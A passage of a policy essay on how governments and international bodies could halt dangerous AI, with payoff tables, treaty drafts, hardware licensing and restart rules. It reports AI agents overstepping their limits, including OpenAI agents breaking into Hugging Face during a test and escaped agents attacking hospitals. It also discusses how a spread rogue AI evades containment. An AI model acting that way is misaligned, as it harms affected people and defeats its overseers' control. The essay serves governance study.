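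An EU regulation of 1996 forbids European companies, including European subsidiaries of American ones, to comply with certain US sanctions. It does not cover AI shutdowns, but the EU could pass a similar rule that does. A developer running a model in a European data centre could then face penalties in the United States for continuing to run it and in a European court for stopping. The two governments could avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing in advance to exempt hospitals from a halt for a few days, unless the hospitals' own use of the model was dangerous.

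### How allies read the June shutdown

The June order against Anthropic gave allied governments no such opportunity. Christakis criticises Washington for failing to consult or even notify them, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

French politicians from opposing parties reacted similarly. Bruno Retailleau, on the right, warned that others can cut off a dependent nation overnight, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesman said the episode showed that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, but that measures should not discriminate against partners.

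Commentators elsewhere drew the same lesson. Kohli, who heads an alliance of Indian start-ups, argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (2026) that no country should be "one Friday-evening directive away from disruption". Elly Rostoum wrote for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, that Washington had shown it could use access to AI as a foreign-policy lever and leave those affected without meaningful recourse.

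Christakis rejects the claim that the United States was deliberately targeting Europe, since American users lost the models too, and he is probably right. Dependence is still a worry without a hostile motive, because a hospital in Lyon loses the same service whether or not Washington meant to cut it off.

Competitors used the shutdown to promote alternatives. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and marketed it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model a day later, and Japan's Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that none of this was a coincidence. But training a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so the order can have affected only the timing and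 marketing of the earliest releases.

Europe's plans for independence also began earlier. In March, 25 chief executives of European cloud companies asked for ownership and "effective control" requirements in a planned EU law on cloud computing and AI, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre. The June order strengthened their argument but did not make independence easy. For instance, Rio's model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that American companies' sovereignty products often change how a customer depends on them.

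More independence would protect countries from a mistaken American order, but it would also make a justified worldwide halt harder. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 everywhere because it ran every copy. If each country hosted its own model, or downloaded an open one, dozens of governments might have to act.

### When each state waits for the other

Even governments that agree about a danger may not halt their AI systems, because each may fear falling behind the other. Suppose states A and B both run AI systems that could cause a disaster in both countries. If only one state stops, it loses 20 units of economic and military advantage and the other gains 20. Each state would lose 1,000 units in a disaster. The probability of a disaster is 1 per cent if one state keeps running its systems and 2 per cent if both do, so each state's expected loss from disaster is 10 units in the first case and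 20 in the second.

In the table, A's result comes first and B's second.

| | B halts | B keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
| **A keeps running** | 10, −30 | −20, −20 |

If B halts, A gets 10 by running and 0 by halting. If B keeps running, A gets −20 by running and −30 by halting. A does better by running in either case, and so does B. Both therefore run and each loses 20, although each would have been better off if both had halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

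Now suppose the systems are more dangerous, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster if one state runs them and 6 per cent if both do.

| | B halts | B keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −70, −30 |
| **A keeps running** | −30, −70 | −60, −60 |

If B halts, A now prefers to halt too, because the advantage of running alone no longer outweighs the danger. But if B keeps running, A still prefers to run, because by halting alone it would lose its position and reduce the risk only slightly. This is an assurance game, in which each state will halt if it is sure enough that the other will.

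Let g be a state's gain from running AI alone, c its competitive loss from halting alone, and L its loss from a disaster. Let p₁ be the chance of disaster if one of two states runs AI and p₂ the chance if both do. A state prefers to join the other's halt when p₁L > g. It prefers to keep running alongside the other when c > (p₂ − p₁)L. When both conditions hold, the states are in an assurance game. If the danger is so great that only the first condition holds, each state should halt whatever the other does.

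With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk from one state's systems passes 2 per cent. An agent already spreading through both countries' hospitals would probably pose a greater risk than that. A race to build a stronger model is more likely to remain a prisoner's dilemma, because the possible gain is large and the danger is uncertain.

Both governments also have to believe that the danger is high. If government A puts the risk at 1 per cent and government B puts it at 5 per cent, A will keep the AI running whatever B does, and B will do the same once it realises this. Joint tests of the AI might then achieve more than promises to shut it down.

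### What verification and hotlines change

In the assurance game above, A should halt if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that B will halt. If A would lose 50 units instead of 20 by halting alone, it needs to be about 57 per cent sure. Inspectors who could confirm a halt would help A reach that level.

Verification can also solve a prisoner's dilemma if a state that catches the other cheating can restart its own systems. Suppose that the gains and risks in the first table build up evenly over 100 days, and B secretly restarts immediately. If A discovers this on day 10 and restarts too, B gains 1 unit from running alone and loses 18 over the remaining 90 days, so it would have done better to stay halted. B gains from cheating only if it can hide the restart for more than about 67 days.

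Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are computing and whether anyone has kept an undeclared copy of the model. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* lists locating chips and checking workloads among the field's open problems. Electricity use would be a poor guide to whether a dangerous model is still running, since a data centre can stop the model and use the same chips for something else.

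Chip smuggling makes it harder to know which sites to inspect. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses checking chips' locations remotely, which could reveal an undeclared site but not which model it was running.

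A hotline lets one government tell another that an attack comes from an escaped agent and not from its armed forces, identify the model, and propose a time for both to stop, but it cannot prove that either has stopped. Communication may be enough if each government wants to stop as long as the other does (an assurance game), but a promise means little if each would rather continue while the other stops (a prisoner's dilemma).

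### US and Chinese contacts in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to create such a channel but have said little about how it will work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line.

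The US and Chinese governments confirmed the plan separately. Both announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and regular talks on risks and benefits, with the next round in or by November. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council calls it AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

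On 10 November, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned U.S.-China channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. Talks between the two countries would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and officials had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

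Trump and Xi may also disagree about the danger, which affects the kind of game they are playing. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). Public remarks are weak evidence of what either government believes, and both agreed to talk.

The channel would also be less useful if officials learned about incidents late, as Australian officials did after the Medicare breach. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could warn Beijing only after the company had noticed and reported the intrusion. Each government needs a rule that companies report incidents quickly, and someone on duty who can order a halt when the other government calls.

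### Stopping an AI that has already spread

A warning may come too late to contain an AI agent where it started. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025), Michael Vermeer considers three responses to a hostile AI that has spread around the world: detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which could disable electronics with electromagnetic pulses; shutting down the global internet; and releasing software that would hunt the AI or compete with it for computing power. He finds that all three could cause enormous harm and that none is sure to work, and he argues for planning and international coordination before such an emergency.

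Each option for halting the AI would need coordination for a different reason. A nuclear explosion in space could look like the start of a war, so the other nuclear powers would have to know about it and believe the explanation. Shutting down the internet would require action by the operators of tens of thousands of separate networks, and would cut off the way most of them communicate. Software that hunts for the AI would enter computers in countries that had not consented, and defenders there might attack it as another intruder.

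Governments could agree in advance on backup communications, a way to authenticate one another's warnings, and which networks to isolate first. These preparations would also help with smaller incidents and be far less dangerous than practising any of the three responses at full scale.

### Sabotaging another state's AI

A state that cannot persuade a rival to halt its AI might try to force a halt. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligent AI, and that this threat could deter the attempt. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

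Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or power plants. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make these steps clear in advance, build AI data centres away from cities, and allow more transparency so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

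In the first payoff table, a credible threat of sabotage would reduce the expected gain from running alone. If sabotage had more than a 50 per cent chance of wiping out the 20-unit advantage, the expected gain would fall below the 10-unit expected loss from a disaster. Each state would then prefer to halt if the other did. But the saboteur risks retaliation. A 2 per cent chance of a war that caused it a 1,000-unit loss would be an expected loss of 20 units, as much as the competitive loss it was trying to avoid.

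Critics doubt that states could credibly threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposes. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a state might not know when its rival's project had become dangerous, and that an attack might only delay it. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, because MAIM calls for attacking a country that has not yet attacked anyone.

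Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfectly clear limits and that states can clarify them through talks. This reasonably answers the objection about unclear limits, but it does not remove the danger of escalation. In June, American officials and Anthropic could not agree on what one test of Fable 5 showed, even though they could speak directly. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less evidence and less chance to check it before recommending an attack.

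MAIM is also mainly a proposal about training. Bombing a large data centre might delay the next model, but it could leave an escaped agent running on smaller machines elsewhere. If the data centre was in the Gulf and the developer was American, the attack could draw in both the host country and the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that overseas data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

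A head of government would probably decide whether to attack, and would have to rely on secret intelligence. The company running the AI could not ask for reasons or challenge the decision in court, though it could do both if its own government ordered the shutdown. A state with a working hotline should at least have to use it before attacking, unless the delay would let the danger spread.

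## Giving the decision to an international body

Governments that do not trust one another to halt dangerous AI could give the decision to an organisation they run together, but they have not yet created one for this purpose. The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, but one assesses scientific evidence and the other hosts discussions between countries (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). Perez found no halting provision in the Council of Europe's AI treaty. In September 2026 the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to regulate their technology, according to an Associated Press story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026).

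### From recommending a halt to stopping chips

Governments could give such a body the power to recommend a halt, to order one, or to stop the hardware itself.

During a disease outbreak, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) consults an Emergency Committee of experts, decides whether to declare an international emergency, and issues recommendations that governments may ignore. In January 2020 the committee split over whether the new coronavirus was an emergency, and the director-general declared one a week later. No government could veto the declaration, but many imposed travel restrictions that the WHO had advised against.

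*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes rapid multinational procedures for halting the deployment of AI models and cites the WHO committee as a precedent. The precedent is weaker than the proposal because the committee only gives advice. A country that wanted to keep its model running could ignore that advice, as some countries ignored the advice on travel.

If an international body could declare an emergency that obliged its members to act, it could order a halt, but the members' own officials and companies would have to carry it out. The UN Security Council can already issue binding orders once it finds a threat to international peace. It made such a finding about Ebola in September 2014, so it could probably make one about an AI agent that was spreading through several countries. However, the WHO had known about the Ebola outbreak for six months when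 the Council made that finding.

An international body that controlled the hardware could carry out a shutdown as well as order one. If AI chips needed its permission to run, it could stop them without help from the country they were in.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed design is a draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

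The treaty would mostly stop training and let existing AI services continue. It measures training in FLOP, the number of calculations a training run uses. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Some models that existed in 2025 took more than the legal limit to train, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

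The powers are divided as follows:

- The **Executive Council**, which at first has only the United States and China as members, sets policy, approves surprise inspections and appoints the Director-General. It acts only by consensus.
- The **Coalition Technical Body** tracks chips and monitors training. It can order a pause in one training run or a whole class of runs, but either Council member can veto its decisions.
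- The **Director-General**, who heads the technical body, can change the training limits immediately in an urgent case. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Either country could easily prevent a large training run from starting, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it in writing. Stopping a run already under way would be harder if it belonged to one of the two countries. If the technical body saw alarming behaviour during a run in China and ordered a pause, China could veto the order. The draft also mentions chips that the Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance, but the Council needs consensus, so China would have to agree to have its own chips disabled.

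China could block an inspection in the same way. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every Council member agrees, and the text does not bar the accused from voting.

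A country that suspects a breach can ask for an explanation. The other country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then approves an inspection, the host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A contested case would take about six days plus the Council's decision time. Although fast for a treaty, this would be a slow response to an AI agent that is breaking into hospitals' computer systems.

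If the Council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, require the offending country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. A single country can take these actions without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, that country should try measures such as sanctions first. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but if the United States or China carried out the attack, the consensus rule would apparently let it block a finding against itself.

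When the United States and China disagree, the joint decision gives way to unilateral force. A treaty on these terms would therefore constrain countries with little computing power much more reliably than the two with most of it. The technical body could pause a French training run, for example, and France would have no vote on the Council. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it can act quickly and because no agreement would be viable without both powers. They are probably right that neither would join a body that could outvote it.

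The draft would also do less about AI that developers have already trained. Scher and colleagues accept that if such a system could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference as well, which would be more invasive. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so a limit on training would not have stopped them that day.

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same voting rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement limiting AI. START had a 15-year term and let either side withdraw on six months' notice. MIRI's agreement has no end date, and a country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters. Governments might be more willing to join a temporary agreement, but they could also spend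 its last years preparing to race.

### How existing bodies vote

Three international bodies already decide whether countries have endangered others. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the chemical weapons treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities.

| Body | Votes needed | Who could block a decision | How fast it has acted |
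|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15, with no veto | The United States, China, Russia, France or Britain alone; or any seven members together | Same day, after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990; five days, to sanction North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test |
| OPCW Executive Council | 28 of 41 | Any 14 members | 37 days, from the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus to a plan for destroying Syria's chemical weapons |
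| IAEA Board of Governors | More than half of those voting, to find a breach | Half of those voting | About seven weeks, from demanding a special inspection of North Korea in 1993 to referring it to the Security Council |

The Security Council is the fastest option when its permanent members agree, but it can be useless when they disagree. A permanent member may veto binding measures even when its own conduct is at issue. The United States could therefore veto an order to halt an American AI system, even if that system were the most dangerous in the world, and China could do the same for a Chinese one.

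The OPCW has acted against the wishes of great powers. In July 2020 its Council condemned Syria for chemical attacks in 2017 and set a deadline for declaring its remaining weapons. The decision received 29 votes, one more than it needed, with Russia and China opposed. But Syria missed the deadline, and the OPCW could do little more than suspend some of its membership rights. The Council acted faster in 2013 because the United States and Russia had already negotiated the plan. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection.

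The IAEA's Board can find that a country has broken its commitments even if a great power objects. It can then report the country to the Security Council and the General Assembly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, in which serious violators could also lose access to shared computing power. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that referral is weak because states with vetoes can protect themselves and their allies from sanctions.

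Referral can also take years. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment site in August 2002, but the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. After North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Board referred the case within five weeks, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions until the country tested a bomb in 2006. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach again. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, without waiting for the Security Council.

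In all these bodies, the suspect activity continues while members argue. For AI, members could reverse this default by requiring systems to stop unless enough countries agreed to keep them running. Hardware would have to enforce this rule.

### Chips that need several countries' permission

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips could enforce an international agreement. Each AI chip would be inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could block work that broke the rules. The chip's owner or "a quorum of states" could set these rules.

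Suppose five countries agree that AI chips may run only with permission from at least three of them. The process might go as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores five public keys in each guarantee processor. These let it check the countries' signatures but not forge them. Each country keeps its own secret signing key.
2. A chip that needs a new licence sends a request containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
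3. An international office writes a licence that specifies the chip, the permitted work and the amount of computation.
4. The countries that approve sign the licence separately.
5. The guarantee processor counts the valid signatures. If there are at least three, it lets the AI chip run until the licence is used up.
6. To stop the chip, three countries refuse to sign the next licence.

The countries could instead split a single key among themselves with Shamir's method, but separate signatures also show who approved.

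In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes licences of this sort as part of a plan to prevent superintelligence. A "governor" would license a limited amount of training or inference, after which the user would need new permission. He also describes chips that would run only in approved locations or connect only to approved chips. A licence measured in calculations has an advantage over one with an expiry date, which an operator might evade by turning back a chip's clock. A licence for 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would last an H100 about an hour at full speed, or two hours at half speed.

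The length of a chip's licence determines how quickly countries can stop the chip by refusing to renew the licence. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a compulsory software update every three months, though the interval could change. If countries could halt chips only by withholding that update, a dangerous system might run for another 90 days. Hourly licences would cut the delay to an hour, but a failed network connection could then stop a hospital's AI. It would be better to combine a longer licence with a stop message that three countries could sign at any time. If an operator kept the message from reaching the chip, the chip would still stop when its licence ran out.

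Licensing also reverses the effect of a veto. At the Security Council, one permanent member can keep a dangerous system running by voting against a halt. If every licence needed the consent of both the United States and China, either could stop the other's chips by doing nothing. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option, in which the two countries install kill switches in each other's chip clusters to deter withdrawal from the treaty. This would prevent a country from using its veto to protect its own AI, but each government would have to give its rival the power to shut down AI services throughout the domestic economy.

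Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider requiring consensus among designated approvers or a supermajority of members. They also consider a basic set of rules that would serve as a "bill of rights" and as a fallback if members could not agree on new rules. Such rules could keep a hospital's software running during a diplomatic dispute. They would also have to prevent a dangerous agent from passing itself off as hospital software, but nobody yet has a reliable way for a chip to distinguish the two.

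### What the chips would need

*flex HEGs memo* (2024), an earlier document hosted on Bengio's website, sets two requirements. Nobody should be able to get around the check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The first is harder to meet because the chip's owner has physical possession of it and could be a government with excellent engineers. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the enclosure would detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys. It could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

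Rival countries would also need to trust the design. The US National Security Agency has been suspected of deliberately weakening encryption standards, so Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust an American guarantee processor without verifying it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the parts together or use two guarantee processors, one from each side, that must produce the same output. Each side could also make an enclosure, with one nested inside the other.

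Somebody would then have to check what the factories produced. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, inspectors from each bloc and detailed tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. For 100 chips, it would be about 10 per cent. Testing at this rate may be enough to catch a plan to train a large illegal model, but a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model's weights.

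Much of this does not exist yet, including an enclosure that rival states accept as secure against each other, a common chip design, and an organisation to issue the licences. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that good mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and had seen little progress by late 2025. They think engineers could modify existing chips within one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Even a complete system would not control small numbers of unregistered chips, and an escaped agent could run on those.

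### The case for an international decider

The argument for giving the decision to an international body has three premises: the danger is shared, other countries would not trust any single state to decide, and computing power is concentrated in so few places that a small group could halt most of it.

The danger is clearly shared when an AI system can spread across borders. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a global halt. But governments disagree about how large the danger is, and many emergencies would be local. If a faulty agent disrupted medicine orders in one country, that country's health minister would judge the harm better than an international council.

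Washington did not warn its allies before the June order against Anthropic, which is good evidence for the premise about trust. But a country that distrusts the United States may also distrust a council where only the United States and China have votes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that there may be no organisation that all parties would trust to inspect their AI programmes closely. It proposes having the hardware check compliance, so that no outsider has to see the details. That would reduce the trust needed for verification, but countries would still have to trust whoever decided when to stop the chips.

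The concentration of AI computing power in a few countries is the best-supported premise in the argument for an international body, but it gives that argument the least support. An agreement between the United States and China would cover about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but the United States could halt 72 per cent on its own. An international body would add the remaining computing power and the consent of other countries, and their consent may matter more than the computing power.

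The three premises, if true, support giving affected countries some influence over the decision, but they do not show that an international body must make it. A duty to consult those countries, or a right for them to demand a halt, might provide that influence while national governments kept the authority to give orders.

### Would its orders be legitimate?

People generally have a claim to a say in decisions that could seriously harm them. A hospital patient in Kenya could suffer if an American model attacked the hospital's computers, or if a foreign government shut down a model the hospital needed. An international body could represent the patient's country in both cases, which is the best moral argument for creating such a body. MIRI's two-member Council would not provide that representation. Scher and colleagues would let the Council invite other countries to its discussions but not give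 them a vote.

Giving every country an equal vote would have problems too. A government representing a few thousand people would count as much as India's, and countries with no data centres could outvote those that would bear most of the cost of a halt. A body might therefore require two majorities, one of all its members and another of the countries hosting the affected systems. That would be fairer, but it would also give the hosts another way to block a halt.

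Companies and users would need a way to challenge a mistaken order, as the UN Security Council's terrorism sanctions show. In 2001 the Council froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, without giving him a hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's rules enforcing the freeze against him because they violated his right to defend himself. The UN then created an ombudsperson to examine such complaints, and it removed Kadi from its sanctions list in 2012, eleven years after the freeze. A developer whose model was halted by mistake would need the order reversed much faster than that.

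### Refusal and abuse

The most serious practical objection is that great powers would refuse to give up the decision. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) describes AI as a fast-moving challenge on which countries have no consensus and are even less willing to coordinate. When more than 200 signatories asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted little concrete progress, largely because of American opposition. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

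Supporters can reply that a crisis might change this, as the atomic bomb did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that critics of an "IAEA for AI" see no comparable agreement about AI's risks today. The IAEA was also slow to arrive, beginning work twelve years after Hiroshima. Governments that wanted an AI body ready for an emergency would have to create it before most of them felt the need.

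An organisation that controlled the chips could abuse that power, and anyone who captured it could threaten to shut down any country's hospitals, banks or army. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous because it might leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That reply is strong if superintelligence is close and controllable, but it is a weaker defence of any particular off-switch, since governments could limit training without letting an international body stop every chip.

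An international body with the power to shut down AI is also safer if it can't build AI itself. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an international project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence, partly to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The project would limit that country, but its managers would control both the most powerful AI and everyone else's access to it. A body that could only halt systems would have less to gain from raising a false alarm.

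Most proposals for a new agency are more modest. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes an international agency that would gather evidence and support common standards for safety testing, without licensing every model. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an agency that would also grant approvals. Governments could realistically begin with the first kind of agency and add a narrow emergency power.

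The OPCW's rule on challenge inspections would be a good model for an international power to order a shutdown. A country under attack from a foreign AI agent could submit its evidence and demand a 72-hour halt. The host country would have to stop the agent unless three-quarters of the members, excluding the two countries involved, voted within 12 hours that the request was frivolous or abusive. No great power could veto the halt, and none would have to let a rival control its chips.

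A hostile government might use such requests to harass a competitor, so the agreement would need to limit their number and exempt hospitals and other critical services. The host could also refuse, since its own police and companies would carry out the halt. But it would be openly breaking a promise while its AI agent attacked another country, which would give other governments clear grounds for sanctions. The United States and China might accept this arrangement more readily than joint control of their chips, because each could use the same rule to stop an attack by the other's AI.

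## Who decides when halted systems may restart

A 72-hour halt modelled on the chemical weapons treaty would end by itself. Most existing and proposed shutdown powers have no such limit, so a law has to answer three questions about the restart:

- Who may end the halt?
- Who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive?
- What happens if nobody decides?

Legislators tend to neglect the last question, although it may settle the outcome more often than the other two.

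### Thirty days of silence

When an official neither approves nor rejects a restart, the terms of the halt order determine whether the system stays off. Suppose that on 1 March a health minister halts the AI agent that orders a country's medicines. The software firm submits a repair on 20 March, but the minister's staff are busy and nobody wants to sign, so the minister still hasn't decided by 31 March. If the halt order has a lapse clause that ends it after 30 days unless the minister renews it, hospitals may switch the agent back on that day. If the order is open-ended, the agent stays off, possibly for years.

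To compare the two rules, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is still dangerous. Restarting a dangerous agent would cause a loss of 2,000 units, and keeping a safe one off for another month would cause a loss of 60. Letting the order lapse then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2,000 = 200, while keeping the agent off has an expected loss of 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the open-ended order is better.

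A minister's failure to renew a shutdown order may be evidence that the halted system is safe. Suppose that 10 per cent of halted systems are dangerous, and that a minister with a one-month deadline would renew 90 per cent of orders against dangerous systems and 30 per cent of orders against safe ones. The chance that a system is dangerous and its order is not renewed is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that it is safe and its order is not renewed is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If the month passes without a renewal, the chance that the system is dangerous therefore falls from 10 per cent to 0.01 / 0.64, or about 1.6 per cent.

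| What silence means | Chance that the agent is dangerous | Expected loss if it restarts | Expected loss if it stays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 200 | 54 |
| The minister probably saw no danger | 1.6% | 31 | 59 |

A lapse clause, which ends a shutdown order unless officials renew it, works best when officials are paying attention and can renew the order. An AI agent that had disrupted the government's communications might also prevent the renewal, and the dangerous system could then restart by default. The law could name deputies to renew the order and let a judge extend it for a few days if officials were unreachable.

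Renewal can also become routine. Emergencies under the main US sanctions law expire after a year unless the president renews them, yet they often last nearly a decade. A lapse clause is a stronger check if each renewal requires a new written finding and the agreement of someone other than the original decider.

### How the June order ended

The order against Anthropic ended through negotiation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had imposed the halt, and he also decided when it was over.

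Lutnick allowed a partial restart on Friday 26 June. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list of partners at any time (The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*).

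He did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first. That order made some sense because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone with an email address could use Fable 5.

More agencies also had a say over restarting Fable 5 than over halting it. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reported that other agencies considered the model safe to release, but that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to agree. The original order had needed no interagency review, as a Commerce official later told Congress. There is a good argument for requiring more approvals to restart a system than to halt it, but no published rule required that here, and the Pentagon, one of the agencies with an apparent veto, was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

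Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases and that, when it doesn't, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the restored product is slightly less useful to some users.

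Anthropic reports that the government's AI testing center thought as highly of the old safeguards as of the new ones. If so, it is unclear what the classifier had to achieve before the government would lift the order. The government has not published its test results.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes his letter, which says Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. DW adds that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic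 broke its commitments.

Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. It promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

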